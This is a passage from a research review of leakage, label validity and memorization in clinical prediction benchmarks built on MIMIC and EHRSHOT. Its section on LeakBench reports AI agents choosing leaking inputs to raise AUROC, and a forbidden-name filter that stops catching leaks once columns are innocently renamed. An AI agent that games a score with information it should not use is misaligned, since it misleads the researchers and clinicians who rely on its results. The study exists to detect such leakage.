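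The codes work so well because they describe the whole stay, including how it ended. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. Only the abdominal pain is known on the first day, but the final list of codes also includes the appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest.

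The most influential codes show this. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and an encounter for palliative care by 98, with the other codes held fixed. The random forest relied most on palliative care, and XGBoost on do-not-resuscitate status. One subtler clue was a superficial injury to the cornea. It was XGBoost's 17th most important code, possibly because doctors document such a minor problem only when the patient is stable.

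These models had to learn from labelled cases that a code for brain death is associated with dying. A language model already links the two, so the same codes in a zero-shot prompt would reveal the answer without any further training.

To see how common the practice is, the team reviewed 100 frequently cited studies that built prediction models on MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used that admission's ICD codes as inputs, even though the documentation of both datasets warns against it. The review didn't measure how much this mistake inflated each study's results, or how common it is in studies of private hospital data, where outsiders have less chance of noticing it.

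Keeping only the diagnosis codes that US hospitals flag as "present on admission" doesn't solve this problem. Coders assign the flag after they assign the code, so it records a later judgement about what was true at admission. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, provided nobody has revised them since.

### When something happened and when staff could know it

Inputs with timestamps can leak too, because an entry may have more than one time. Event time is when something happened, such as when a nurse drew blood. Storage time is when the result entered the record and staff could read it. Suppose that at 11:15 pm a nurse draws another sample from the 71-year-old woman in the first section, and the laboratory files the result at 12:25 am. If the prediction time is 11:59 pm, a filter on event time keeps the result, although no doctor could have seen it by then.

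Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this difference in *EarlyDx*, a benchmark for diagnosing patients at admission. In MIMIC-IV, storage time lagged event time by a median of 1.2 hours for lab results and 1.8 hours for radiology reports. Their main results use event time. When they switched to storage time, they lost 19.3% of the radiology reports and 2.7% of the lab results, and the input changed for about a quarter of patients. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.546 to 0.512 for a model they had trained. This loss is small and much less serious than leaking diagnosis codes. Still, their prediction time is at the end of the emergency work-up, when many results are still pending, and a hospital would choose similar moments in practice.

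Ramadan and colleagues recommend filtering on storage time. This is not always possible, since MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes have no timestamp of either kind.

MedJev's readmission score, discussed in the previous section, has the same problem. Lee and colleagues removed discharge-stamped diagnoses from the 24-hour tasks, which protects the score for death in hospital. But the readmission prediction is made at discharge, and their printed sample input includes the stay's diagnoses and billing group. A hospital running MedJev at the moment of discharge would not usually have these yet. They probably inflate the score only a little, because they don't reveal whether the patient will come back.

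A single input that looks harmless can leak information about the outcome. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, re-examined their earlier model, which predicted death using data from the first 48 hours in intensive care. They found that they had given it the total length of the ICU stay alongside age and sex. That length is unknown until the stay ends, and in their data, patients who stayed longer died more often. They removed this input and withdrew the earlier results.

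### ClinicRealm's score on clinical notes

The most striking zero-shot score for predicting death in hospital comes from free text. In April 2025, Zhu, Gao and colleagues prompted language models with clinical notes from MIMIC-IV for the preprint of their benchmark *ClinicRealm*, and DeepSeek-R1 reached an AUROC of 0.976. With structured records, the best prompted model was GPT-4o, at 0.860. This gap does not by itself show that notes contain much better warning signs than lab values and vital signs do.

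The appendix shows that the notes were discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay to record what happened and where the patient went next. In MIMIC-IV, these summaries normally have sections for the patient's disposition and condition at discharge, and for a patient who died the disposition is usually "Expired". Zhu and colleagues report removing de-identification placeholders, punctuation and extra spaces, and converting the text to lower case, but they describe no step that removed the hospital course or the outcome. They then prompt the model to use the discharge summary to estimate how likely the patient is not to survive "their current hospital stay".

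Each summary was written entirely after the outcome, which shows leakage in the sense that matters for prediction. It is still unclear how many summaries stated the death explicitly and how many only implied it.

Two other results suggest that the answer was easy to find. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, scored 0.966 on the summaries, almost as high as models more than a hundred times its size, but only 0.635 on structured records with the basic prompt. The second result is that DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.582 on readmission, while the related DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.873 on the same summaries. Zhu and colleagues counted death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission. If this included the 17 test patients who died in hospital, they made up 17 of the 53 positive cases. A model might give these patients no chance of readmission because they were dead, and so rank them below everybody else. It would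 then get every comparison between them and the negative cases wrong, and its AUROC could be at most 36/53, or 0.68. If it ranked the other 36 positive cases about as well as the best models did, with an AUROC of 0.86, its overall score would be 0.58, almost exactly DeepSeek-R1's score. The match could be a coincidence, and badly formatted answers might also explain the drop.

The same study's comparison with fine-tuned models is also uneven in input length. The large prompted models could process up to 8,192 tokens of each summary, but the fine-tuned ones could process only 512, which probably covers little more than the opening. Part of the large models' advantage may come from having the rest of the summary as input.

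The journal version of *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) no longer presents the discharge-summary task as forecasting. It calls the task "retrospective document classification" and describes it as a stand-in for automated coding. That description is fair, and the new version's best score, 0.979, is good evidence that language models can extract an outcome from a long document. Five clinicians also rated the best model's written reasoning on this task 4.65 out of 5 for clarity and clinical utility, but they were rating explanations of deaths that had already happened.

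The new version also has a proper forecasting test, which uses admission notes from the first 24 hours of stays in MIMIC-III. DeepSeek-R1 did best with an AUROC of 0.908, followed by GPT-5 at 0.898 and the best fine-tuned model at 0.880. If we pair a patient who died with one who survived, a model with an AUROC of 0.979 gives the survivor the higher risk in 2.1% of pairs. At 0.908 this happens in 9.2% of pairs, more than four times as often. The two tests use different patients, so the leak may not explain the whole difference. But 0.908 is still a strong result, and it is the number to quote for zero-shot prediction of death from notes.

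GPT-4o scored 0.860 on structured records with a prompt that contained a sample patient and a sample answer. Without that example, it scored only 0.762, according to the journal version, and in the preprint no model scored above 0.781 with the basic prompt. For stays longer than a week, Zhu and colleagues kept the measurements from the final seven days, so the structured inputs seem to run up to the end of the stay, when a dying patient's vital signs may be failing. If so, both the notes and the structured records included information from too late in the stay for either result to be a forecast that a doctor could have had on day one.

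### Agents that pick leaking inputs

Researchers increasingly use AI agents to build risk models. These agents are language models that can run code and make a series of decisions on their own. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether such agents use only information available at the prediction time. The agents inspected a dataset with Python, chose inputs and settings for a conventional model that predicts death in hospital, and tried to get the highest AUROC. They did not make predictions about patients themselves.

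The main test used synthetic admissions so that the researchers knew which inputs leaked: length of stay, procedures, and complications that arose after admission. When the instructions didn't mention a prediction time, agents based on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-astra each chose at least one leaking input in all 10 runs. When told to predict at admission and use nothing later, neither chose any leaking inputs in 10 runs. A single trial with Claude Fable 5.1 had no leak under either instruction.

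Nobody had told the agents when the prediction was supposed to happen, and the leaking inputs did improve the score they had to maximize, so it would be wrong to call the first result cheating. A simple procedure with no language model, which adds whichever input raises the AUROC most, also picked the leaking inputs. The 37 studies in the review by Ramadan and colleagues suggest that people face the same pressure to maximize a score.

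The second result is encouraging but not conclusive, because zero leaks in 10 runs is compatible with a true leak rate as high as 31%. In August 2026, Bao and colleagues had tested older models and found that DeepSeek-V3 still leaked in 9 of 10 runs after being given the rule, and GPT-4o in 4 of 10. They no longer have the full logs of those runs.

A reliable check for leaks has to trace where each input came from rather than rely on column names. When the researchers gave the leaking columns innocent names, such as "severity index" for length of stay, a filter based on a list of forbidden names went from catching every leak to catching none. A program that traced each input back to its source column still caught them all. Someone could still fool that program by declaring a false source, and it does not cover leaks that arise when an agent's own code preprocesses the data. Independent clinicians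 have not yet confirmed the researchers' decisions about which inputs count as available. This confirmation matters more for the real hospital data than for the synthetic admissions.

### Why AUROC can hide a leak

Bao and colleagues compared two versions of a model on 430,731 real admissions from MIMIC-IV, one fitted with late lab results, length of stay and procedures, and one without. These inputs can leak the answer, and including them raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07. Someone who looked only at AUROC might have mistaken the gain for an ordinary improvement.

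An invented example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose 200 of 10,000 admissions end in death, which is about the death rate in MIMIC-IV. A model that hasn't seen the answers ranks 980 of the 9,800 survivors as most likely to die, then all 200 patients who died, then the remaining survivors. Each patient who died ranks above 90% of the survivors, so the AUROC is 0.90. But precision is low even at its highest, which comes at the last death, when only 200 of the 1,180 patients ranked so far have died. The average precision over all the deaths is 0.09.

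Now a leaking code identifies half of the deaths with certainty. Those 100 patients rank above all of the survivors instead of 90% of them, and the other 100 who died stay where they were.

| | AUROC | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest model | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| With the leaking code | 0.95 | 0.57 |

AUROC can rise by no more than 0.10, because the model without the leak already ranks the patient who died above the survivor in 90% of pairs. The 980 survivors at the top of the list greatly lower AUPRC because they outnumber the deaths almost five to one, and the leak moves half of the deaths above them.

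AUPRC is therefore more useful for detecting leakage, but selecting inputs by AUPRC doesn't prevent it. When Bao and colleagues reran the simple selection procedure with AUPRC as its target, it chose every leaking input in all 10 runs, just as it had with AUROC. However sensitive a score is, it can't be used on its own to distinguish a real improvement from one caused by leakage.

### When the record already states the diagnosis

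The answer may also appear in information the model is allowed to use. If a radiology report from before admission includes "subarachnoid hemorrhage", a model that gives this as the diagnosis has copied it, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it would do with a patient nobody had diagnosed yet.

EarlyDx is one of the few benchmarks designed to separate these two abilities. It covers 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission. Models get only what was in the record by the time of admission and must name the diagnoses in their own words. The correct answers are the diagnoses the hospital billed for the emergency visit, which avoids some of the hindsight in discharge codes. People still assign these diagnoses after the fact, so Li, Guo and colleagues had a language model check each one against the early record. It classified 32.7% as fully supported, 37.0% as partly supported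 and 30.4% as unsupported. Only the fully supported diagnoses count toward the main score. Four clinicians re-rated a sample of 1,000 visits, and at least three agreed with the language model in 76% of cases.

The input contains 43% of the fully supported diagnoses word for word. Zero-shot models recovered 37% to 65% of these, but only 3% to 31% of the diagnoses they had to infer. The specialized medical models did worst on the inferred diagnoses, recovering 3% to 6%. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the benchmark recovered 74% of the word-for-word diagnoses and 56% of the inferred ones. A clinician working from the same text did about equally well on both, at 45% and 48%.

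These percentages don't fit the study's own main results. A model's recall over all supported diagnoses must lie between its recall on stated diagnoses and its recall on unstated ones. But GPT-5.5 recovered 77% of all supported diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 83%, both far above 65%, the best zero-shot result on stated diagnoses. The clinician's overall figure, 68%, has the same problem. Perhaps the two analyses used different samples of patients, or different rules for matching a model's wording to the official diagnosis. Every model did worse on unstated diagnoses, and that pattern may well be real, but the range of 3% to 31% shouldn't be taken as a reliable measure of how well these models can infer diagnoses.

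Copying matters less for the outcome predictions in the previous section, because a first-day record doesn't contain the patient's eventual length of stay. But an early note might mention that the family has chosen comfort care, and a model that predicts death from that note is repeating what the staff already know.

### What a memorization test can detect

MIMIC text has circulated for years, so a large model's training data might have included some of the test patients' records. To look for signs of this, Li, Guo and colleagues cut radiology reports in half, had three models continue them, and compared each continuation with the real second half. As a control, they compared each continuation with a random report from the same collection.

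Nemotron-550B, an open-weight model, never reproduced ten tokens in a row. GPT-5.5 did so at a rate of 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 3.2%, compared with zero for the control. The longest match was twelve tokens. The researchers conclude that this is too little evidence to establish memorization, because radiologists use many stock phrases and the samples for the two commercial models were small.

The control is also rather weak. The first half of a report gives the body part, the type of scan and the patient's problem. A model that had never seen the report could use these details to guess phrases from the second half, but they wouldn't help it match a random report about something else. One would therefore expect a competent model with no memory of MIMIC to score somewhat above the control.

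A negative result is even harder to interpret, because a model can train on a text and still show almost no sign of it when asked to continue a passage. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested models whose developers had disclosed their training data. Me-LLaMA had trained on MIMIC-III notes, and when given 50 tokens of a note it reproduced a run of at least 30 tokens in 15.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Llama 2, the general model it was built from. So this kind of test can detect heavy exposure. But Meditron-7B had trained on full-text articles from PubMed Central, and it reproduced runs of that length in only 0.25% of cases, hardly more than Llama 2's 0.18%.

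Li, Guo and colleagues offer another argument against contamination: a model that had memorized the patients should be able to name diagnoses that the record doesn't state, and the zero-shot models were bad at this. The argument has some force, but it depends on the recall figures that don't add up. It also assumes that a model that had memorized a patient's radiology report would have memorized the billed diagnoses too.

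It is unclear how much memorized text would help a model predict outcomes. The test prompt lists lab values and drugs without the patient's name or any true date, so the model would have to recognize from that list a patient whose discharge summary it had seen in training. It could more plausibly benefit from general familiarity with one hospital's notes, but that benefit might also be small. In ClinicRealm's 24-hour test, the fine-tuned GatorTron model, whose original training data included MIMIC-III notes, scored lower than DeepSeek-R1, though it is also a much smaller model.

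### Did MedJev train on its test patients?

Contamination is a concrete concern for MedJev because the MIMIC-IV notes used to adapt it include discharge summaries. Lee and colleagues kept training and test patients apart for the conventional baselines and for the later adjustment of MedJev's probabilities. They do not say whether they also left the test patients' notes out of the adaptation, so contamination is possible but not established.

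Adapting MedJev on the test patients' notes could have had only a limited effect on the headline result, since the unadapted Qwen3.5-9B scored only 0.027 lower on death in hospital. That difference (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.054) also includes the benefit of an intermediate training stage that taught the model to answer structured questions in general. MedJev's lower score on admission two hours after arrival would also be unexpected if it had memorized how the visits ended. Repeating the adaptation without the test patients' notes would show whether they affected the results. Until someone does that, Qwen3.5-9B's 0.899 is the safer figure for what a general model of this size can do, and even that figure is safe only if Qwen's own training data contained no MIMIC text.

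### Does restricted access protect EHRSHOT?

EHRSHOT's data use agreement should keep its records out of the text that developers collect from the open web. The records are also less exposed than MIMIC's because the dataset is newer and has no notes for people to quote or turn into practice questions.

But an agreement only restricts who gets the data, and those people can still expose a model to it. MIMIC-III has the same kind of restriction, yet Me-LLaMA was trained on its notes. Researchers also send restricted records to outside companies to test their models. Zhu and colleagues ran DeepSeek's models on MIMIC-IV through the company's online service, after arranging for no one there to review the data. This shows that copies of test data can reach a model's developer, not that DeepSeek trained on them.

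GPT5-Mini's scores are mildly reassuring. It failed on celiac disease and did poorly on readmission, and a model that had memorized the outcomes should have done much better. Restricted access makes contamination of EHRSHOT unlikely but doesn't rule it out, and neither of the memorization studies above tested EHRSHOT.

### Checks for any paper

A reader can apply most of these checks with only the paper and its appendix.

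- Find the prediction time, then go through the inputs and ask when staff could first have read each one. If the paper predicts something about a hospital stay from that stay's diagnosis codes, assume a leak unless the authors show when each code entered the record.
- See whether the authors filtered on event time or storage time. If it was event time, expect a somewhat lower score in real use, especially when the prediction comes soon after a batch of tests.
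- For free text, look for the type of note and the sections that went into the prompt. A discharge summary can support a prediction about what happens after discharge, if the doctor had finished it by then. It can't support one about the stay it describes.
- Trace calculated inputs, such as severity scores and counts, back to the raw data. A leak is easy to miss once it is part of a total.
- Be suspicious when a very small model scores almost as well as a very large one on a hard task, as Gemma-3-4B did on discharge summaries. The input may simply state the answer.
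- Look at which inputs the model relies on most, and at AUPRC as well as AUROC. If the authors removed a doubtful input and refitted the model, the change in AUPRC is the more revealing number.
- Find out whether anyone trained or adapted the model on data from the same hospital. If so, the authors should say that they excluded the test patients from all of it, notes included, and should report the score of the unadapted model.
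- Treat long verbatim matches in a memorization test as evidence of exposure, but don't treat their absence as evidence that the model never saw the data.
- Give the most weight to results on patients whom the hospital admitted after the model's training ended. Their records can't have been in the training data, whatever its developer has or hasn't disclosed.

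## What do the labels measure?

Even on a benchmark free of leaks, a model can answer questions correctly without judging the patients correctly, because the correct answers are labels that researchers compute from whatever the hospital recorded. Each label stands in for something a doctor or manager wants to know, and some are much better stand-ins than others.

### Length of stay

A patient may stay seven days because she is very ill, or because she was well enough to leave on day four but had to wait for a place in a nursing home. Short stays also include deaths. If the 71-year-old woman in the first section had died in the ICU on 6 March, EHRSHOT's definition would make her long-stay label "no", the same as for a patient who went home well that afternoon. This would lower the measured performance of a model that gave her a high score because she was critically ill. *PORTER* (2026), a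 study of models trained on coded records, leaves out admissions in which the patient died or went home by the prediction time, which excludes deaths on the first day but not those on the third.

Testing a model at other hospitals gives some idea of how much discharge depends on local arrangements. Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, tested a network trained on MIMIC-IV to predict discharge from intensive care within 48 hours. Its inputs are mostly measures of organ function. Its AUROC was 0.716 on MIMIC-IV, but only 0.552 on a collection of US hospitals, 0.570 in Bern and 0.651 in Amsterdam. Networks trained from scratch on those three datasets scored 0.716, 0.759 and 0.823 respectively. The same measurements therefore predicted discharge in all four datasets, but their relationship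 to discharge differed from place to place.

Pardo and colleagues attribute this to bed availability, space on less intensive wards and unit policy. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and one of their results doesn't fit it well. Death should depend more on physiology than discharge does, yet their model for predicting death held up in the US hospitals and Bern but fell to 0.489 in Amsterdam, below the discharge model. Differences in patient mix and in how staff take measurements can evidently make a model fail too.

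Length of stay also has a large component that doesn't depend on the country. *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model* used CLMBR-T, the model trained on Stanford records, to encode the records of patients in an Italian hospital. Predictions from these encodings explained about 70% of the variance in length of stay, and predictions from counts of codes explained 68.5%. The counts did better in some departments, including oncology and rehabilitation.

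### Readmission at admission or at discharge

EHRSHOT's web pages disagree about when the readmission prediction is made. The *Benchmark Tasks* page gives admission, while the front page gives discharge. Figures from another group suggest it is made at discharge. In *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025) counted the entries in each patient's record at the prediction time, using the patient's first label for each task. The median number of medication entries was 25 for long stay, which EHRSHOT predicts at admission, 73 for pancreatic cancer, which it predicts at discharge, and 75 for readmission.

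On the evening of admission, the model would have to predict the whole stay, including whether the patient survives it, and the 30-day window has no start date yet. If the labels are timed at discharge, the task should be easier, and GPT5-Mini's zero-shot score of 0.609 was a weak result.

The later prediction is less useful, though. By 11:59 pm on the day of discharge the patient is usually at home, so staff can arrange a phone call or an early appointment but can't change anything about the stay. *Early Prediction of Unplanned 30-Day Hospital Readmission* argues for predicting sooner, because most programmes to prevent readmission begin near or after discharge, when the ward has little influence left. *PORTER* predicts on the night before discharge, a compromise that leaves staff one morning to act if they already know who is going home.

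### Who counts as readmitted?

A "no" label on the readmission task covers a patient who recovered, one who went back to a different hospital, and one who died at home a week later. MIMIC-IV comes from a single hospital, so researchers can't use it to distinguish the first two. Data from a network of hospitals can make that distinction more often. *epicare and readmission*, documentation from the Canadian hospital data network GEMINI, describes code that links transfers into one episode of care before checking for a return. The code still needs a special rule for patients who transfer out and whose later course is unknown.

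Official measures of hospital quality exclude some ambiguous cases. According to The Tuva Project's *Hospital Readmissions*, which documents open-source software for such measures, a stay doesn't count if the patient died, was transferred elsewhere or left against medical advice, or if the main reason for it was cancer, rehabilitation or mental illness. Excluding patients who died in hospital is clearly right, because they can't be readmitted. Researchers must decide separately how to label deaths after discharge. Zhu and colleagues counted them as readmissions, which at least avoids treating them as good outcomes.

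Planned returns are another problem. The US programme that fines hospitals for excess readmissions counts only non-elective ones, as Myers, Camargo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Expanding Post-Discharge Readmission Metrics in Patients with Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*. EHRSHOT's published definition doesn't exclude elective readmissions. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues found that cancer diagnoses, anti-inflammatory drugs and antihistamines were among the most important inputs to their tree model for this task. They read this as a sign of chronic illness and heavy medication use. It would also fit patients who come back for scheduled chemotherapy, since doctors often give steroids and antihistamines alongside it, in which case the model has partly learned to predict scheduled visits.

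Small choices in the code can change the task even more. PyHealth, an open-source toolkit for building prediction tasks, drops each patient's last visit when it creates readmission labels from MIMIC-III. RHealth, a similar toolkit in R, excludes patients with only one visit and by default counts a return within 15 days as a readmission. Suppose a hospital discharges 100 patients, of whom 10 return within 15 days, 20 return later and 70 never return, and nobody returns twice. The 30 who return are discharged again, so there are 130 discharges, and 10 of them (7.7%) are followed by a return within 15 days. Dropping each patient's last visit leaves only 30 discharges and raises the rate to 33%. The task is then to predict whether a patient who will return will do so within 15 days, but doctors don't know at discharge which patients will return.

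Keeping only the last visit has the opposite effect. In the EHRSHOT cohort of Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 8.2% of patients were readmitted after their first labelled visit but 0.5% after their last. The rate is lower because a readmission normally produces another labelled visit, so a patient's last labelled visit is almost never followed by a readmission.

### Lab results and who gets tested

Models in EHRSHOT predict a lab result just before it arrives, when a doctor has already ordered the test and a nurse has drawn the blood. The prediction therefore can't spare the patient a blood draw, and the doctor will usually do better to wait for the actual result. A laboratory could still use the prediction to process the most worrying samples first, or to repeat a test whose result is far from the prediction in case someone mixed up two tubes, though neither use is an early warning.

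Other studies make predictions early enough that a doctor could stop a drug or order closer monitoring. *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model* (2023) predicts at midnight on the day of admission whether a severe abnormality, such as potassium above 7 mmol/L (EHRSHOT uses 5.5), will appear before discharge. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) predicts the value of a test four hours ahead.

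In all of these tasks, a patient has a platelet label only if somebody ordered a platelet count. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* that the choice of tests depends heavily on the patient's condition and on hospital procedures. Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients and find low platelets in 60. Those results let researchers train and test a model on the 200. Among the other 800, there may be 8 people with low platelets or 80, and the data can't show which. A good score is therefore little evidence that the model can find patients whom doctors have failed to test, or decide which tests to skip. Extending the window to discharge doesn't help, because researchers must still drop the untested patients or assume their platelets were normal.

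### Repeated tests and the previous result

The lab tasks have far more labels than patients. The table uses the counts from EHRSHOT's *Benchmark Tasks* page and omits hemoglobin because its published counts conflict.

| Test | Labels | Patients | Labels per patient | Abnormal labels | Patients with any abnormal label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platelets | 179,618 | 6,063 | 30 | 33.2% | 42% |
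| Potassium | 200,170 | 5,931 | 34 | 2.4% | 22% |
| Glucose | 318,164 | 5,974 | 53 | 1.5% | 23% |
| Sodium | 212,837 | 5,921 | 36 | 28.5% | 62% |

Low glucose is rare as a share of results, but almost a quarter of the patients had it at least once.

Thirty results from one person also carry much less information than thirty results from different people. For a simple average over n labels, with m labels per patient and a correlation of ρ between labels from the same patient, the effective number of independent labels is:

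n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ were 0.5, the 179,618 platelet labels would carry as much information as about 11,700 independent labels. AUROC doesn't follow this formula exactly, but its confidence interval will be too narrow for the same reason unless researchers resample whole patients instead of single labels.

The task is also easier than it sounds. Platelet counts usually change gradually, so the last result is a good guess at the next one. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 results, 330 are low. The count has just fallen from normal to low in 50 cases, has just recovered in another 50, and has kept the same status in the other 900. A rule that repeats the previous status gets 280 of the 330 low results right (85%) and 620 of the 670 normal ones (93%). Its AUROC is the average of the two exact proportions, 0.89. But it misses all 50 new falls, which are the cases a doctor would most want to know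 about.

Any lab score therefore needs this rule as a baseline. Comparing a model with other trained models is not enough, because most of every model's score may come from the previous value. The baseline would also help explain bad results. In predicting whether the next platelet count would be low, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.525 zero-shot, and the model that Shin and Kim trained scored only 0.629. Both scores are surprisingly low if the models were given earlier counts. The inputs may have lacked those counts or obscured them, or the models may have used them badly.

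A better remedy is to redefine the task. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) defines each clinical task by a triggering event, a prediction time and a time horizon, and where appropriate it excludes patients who are already in the target state. Under that rule, a platelet task would include only patients whose count was still normal, and repeating the last value would score 0.5. The exclusion also shrinks the cohort. The study drops any task with fewer than 40 positive or 40 negative cases, which would rule out EHRSHOT's celiac disease task, with 21 positives in its test split.

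### New diagnoses

In EHRSHOT's six diagnosis tasks, a model predicts whether a diagnosis code will appear in a patient's record for the first time within a year of discharge. The disease may be much older. Someone who has had high blood pressure for a decade and has just moved to Stanford gets a "new" diagnosis when a local doctor first records it. A doctor may also enter a code for a disease that is only suspected. And a patient with celiac disease who is never tested is labeled negative, so a model that correctly recognized the disease would be marked wrong.

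A high score for predicting pancreatic cancer may partly reflect tumours that were already causing illness or had already been found. The best count-based model of Gao, Wolpin and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.917 on patients' first labels. In a tree model for the same task, the most influential inputs were diseases of the liver, bile ducts and digestive system, and a general category of digestive tumours also ranked high. One patient they describe had a blocked bile duct, a bile duct infection and abdominal pain, and received the cancer code within the year. The tumour may well have been causing the blockage already. In patients with an earlier tumour code, doctors may have already found the cancer but not yet recorded its exact site.

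Recognizing a hidden tumour a few months early could matter a great deal to the patient, but it is detection of an existing disease. Its value depends on whether the doctors already suspected the tumour, which a label based on the first recorded code doesn't capture. *One Loss to Rule Them All* defines its labels more carefully. For each disease, it specifies one set of events that marks a patient as at risk and another that marks the patient as a case. This task is harder than searching for a set of ICD codes and closer to a clinical question.

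### An audit of chest X-ray labels

Labels can also be wrong by accident. In *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (November 2026), Bui, Tran and colleagues traced the labels of a published dataset back to their source. The dataset pairs 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 MIMIC patients with labels for eight diagnoses, including pneumonia, fracture and tuberculosis.

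A single rule reproduced all eight labels for all but two patients. For each patient, the dataset's builders had taken one admission, searched the titles of its ICD codes for keywords, and copied the result to all of that patient's X-rays. Only 36.0% of the images had labels from the admission in which they were taken, while 31.9% had labels from an earlier admission and 32.0% from a later one. An X-ray taken when a patient was healthy could therefore be labeled as pneumonia because the patient developed it three years later.

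Fewer labels are affected than those figures suggest, because many patients have the same diagnosis at several admissions. When Bui and colleagues applied the rule to each image's own admission, at least one label changed for 36.8% of the images. Of the images originally labelled positive for lung cancer, 13% became negative, compared with 56% for lung infection.

The keywords also caused errors. The most common match for "fracture" was a code for osteoporosis *without* a current fracture. "Lung cancer" matched a malignant tumour anywhere in the body, so only 14.4% of the patients labelled positive had a primary cancer of the lung or bronchus. Of the patients labelled with tuberculosis, 11.1% had a tuberculosis diagnosis, and the rest had other codes, such as those for a skin-test reaction or a past infection. But 89.5% of the patients labelled with pneumonia had a pneumonia diagnosis.

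The audit covered a dataset that a third party derived from MIMIC, so it doesn't discredit MIMIC's own records. It also doesn't apply to EHRSHOT, whose X-ray labels come from software that reads the radiologist's report. But the audited dataset was public, and researchers had already trained models on it. An ordinary table of scores would not have revealed the problem. Bui and colleagues found it by reconstructing the labels from the original codes, which few benchmark users do.

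### When treatment hides the risk

Death in hospital is the most clear-cut label in these benchmarks, but a patient who moves to a hospice and dies the next day still counts as a survivor. A more serious problem is that the outcome also depends on the care the patient received.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that low-risk patients could stay out of hospital. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because patients with both asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other pneumonia patients. The researchers chose not to use their most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned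 the same pattern and others like it that nobody could see.

Some invented numbers show why a correct prediction can be dangerous here. Suppose 90% of patients with asthma go to the ICU, where 4% die, and 10% go to an ordinary ward, where 20% die. Their overall risk is:

P(death | asthma) = 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.056

If 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, compared with 5.6% of those with asthma, then asthma looks protective, and a model that predicts a 5.6% risk for patients with asthma is perfectly calibrated. But a doctor deciding whether one of these patients can do without intensive care needs to know the risk without it, which is 20% in this example. If the hospital used the model to keep these patients out of the ICU, it would remove the treatment that made the prediction accurate.

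A zero-shot model hasn't been trained on this hospital's outcomes, but its training data includes plenty of medical text in which asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. It might therefore rank patients with both conditions as high-risk, which is the right judgement for triage, and score worse than a supervised model that has learned the effects of the hospital's treatment habits. Some of the supervised baselines' lead in predicting death could come from patterns like this, but nobody has measured how much, and it could easily be very little. A language model could also have learned the misleading pattern from published statistics, so the lack of local training doesn't guarantee safety.

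### Operational labels for operational uses

Many of these objections don't apply if the hospital only wants to plan its beds. A patient waiting for a nursing home occupies a bed just as a very sick one does, and a patient's death on day three frees a bed. A long-stay label that mixes illness, paperwork and death therefore measures the right thing for that purpose. So does a readmission label that counts only returns to the same hospital, because a bed manager has no reason to count returns to other hospitals.

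Such uses need probabilities that are accurate on average as well as a good ranking, because a manager plans for a group of patients by adding up their probabilities. When Shin and Kim applied their MIMIC-trained model to EHRSHOT without retraining, it ranked patients for long stay with an AUROC of about 0.76, but its average prediction was 57% when 31% of the stays were long. The manager would have expected 26 too many long stays for every 100 admissions. Adding up the probabilities also doesn't cancel errors that affect every patient in the same direction. If a local nursing home closes, for example, every forecast on the ward becomes too low.

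The seven-day threshold is also a poor fit, since it treats stays of 8 and 40 days alike. A forecast of who will leave within 48 hours, updated hourly, is closer to what a bed manager needs. After training on local data, Pardo and colleagues' discharge models gave nearly calibrated probabilities for this, but their models of death did not.

The hospital also has to use the forecast only for its original purpose. If managers start sending senior doctors to the patients with the highest predicted chance of a long stay, the doctors will see some people who are only waiting for a nursing-home place, and may not see the patients most likely to die within days.

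## Do the scores hold in another hospital or year?

Most of the scores so far come from one of two hospitals, and most of the records date from before 2020. Another hospital would use the model on more recent records, with different patients and practices. A model's ranking of patients by risk often carries over fairly well, but its probabilities often don't. A prompted language model may get the probabilities wrong at every hospital, because the prompt doesn't include how common the outcome is there.

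### Three kinds of shift

Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is, while the records of patients with a given outcome still look the same. In a bad flu winter, twice as many inpatients may die as in summer, but the records of both those who die and those who survive look much as they did then.

Covariate shift means that the mix of patients changes but the risk for people with the same record does not. If a hospital opens a maternity ward, its average patient becomes younger and healthier, but an 80-year-old with sepsis is in as much danger as before. A model that gave the right risk for every possible record would stay accurate, but real models are better on some patients than others, so they can get worse when the mix changes. AUROC can also change even if the model's accuracy for each patient stays the same, because ranking a mix of new mothers and intensive care patients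 by risk is easier than ranking intensive care patients alone.

Concept shift is a change in the relationship between record and outcome. If a hospital starts treating some heart failure at home, a patient who would once have stayed nine days may leave on day four. The model's prediction of a long stay would then be wrong for her. Adjusting every prediction for the lower overall rate of long stays won't correct this error, because the new service doesn't affect most other patients.

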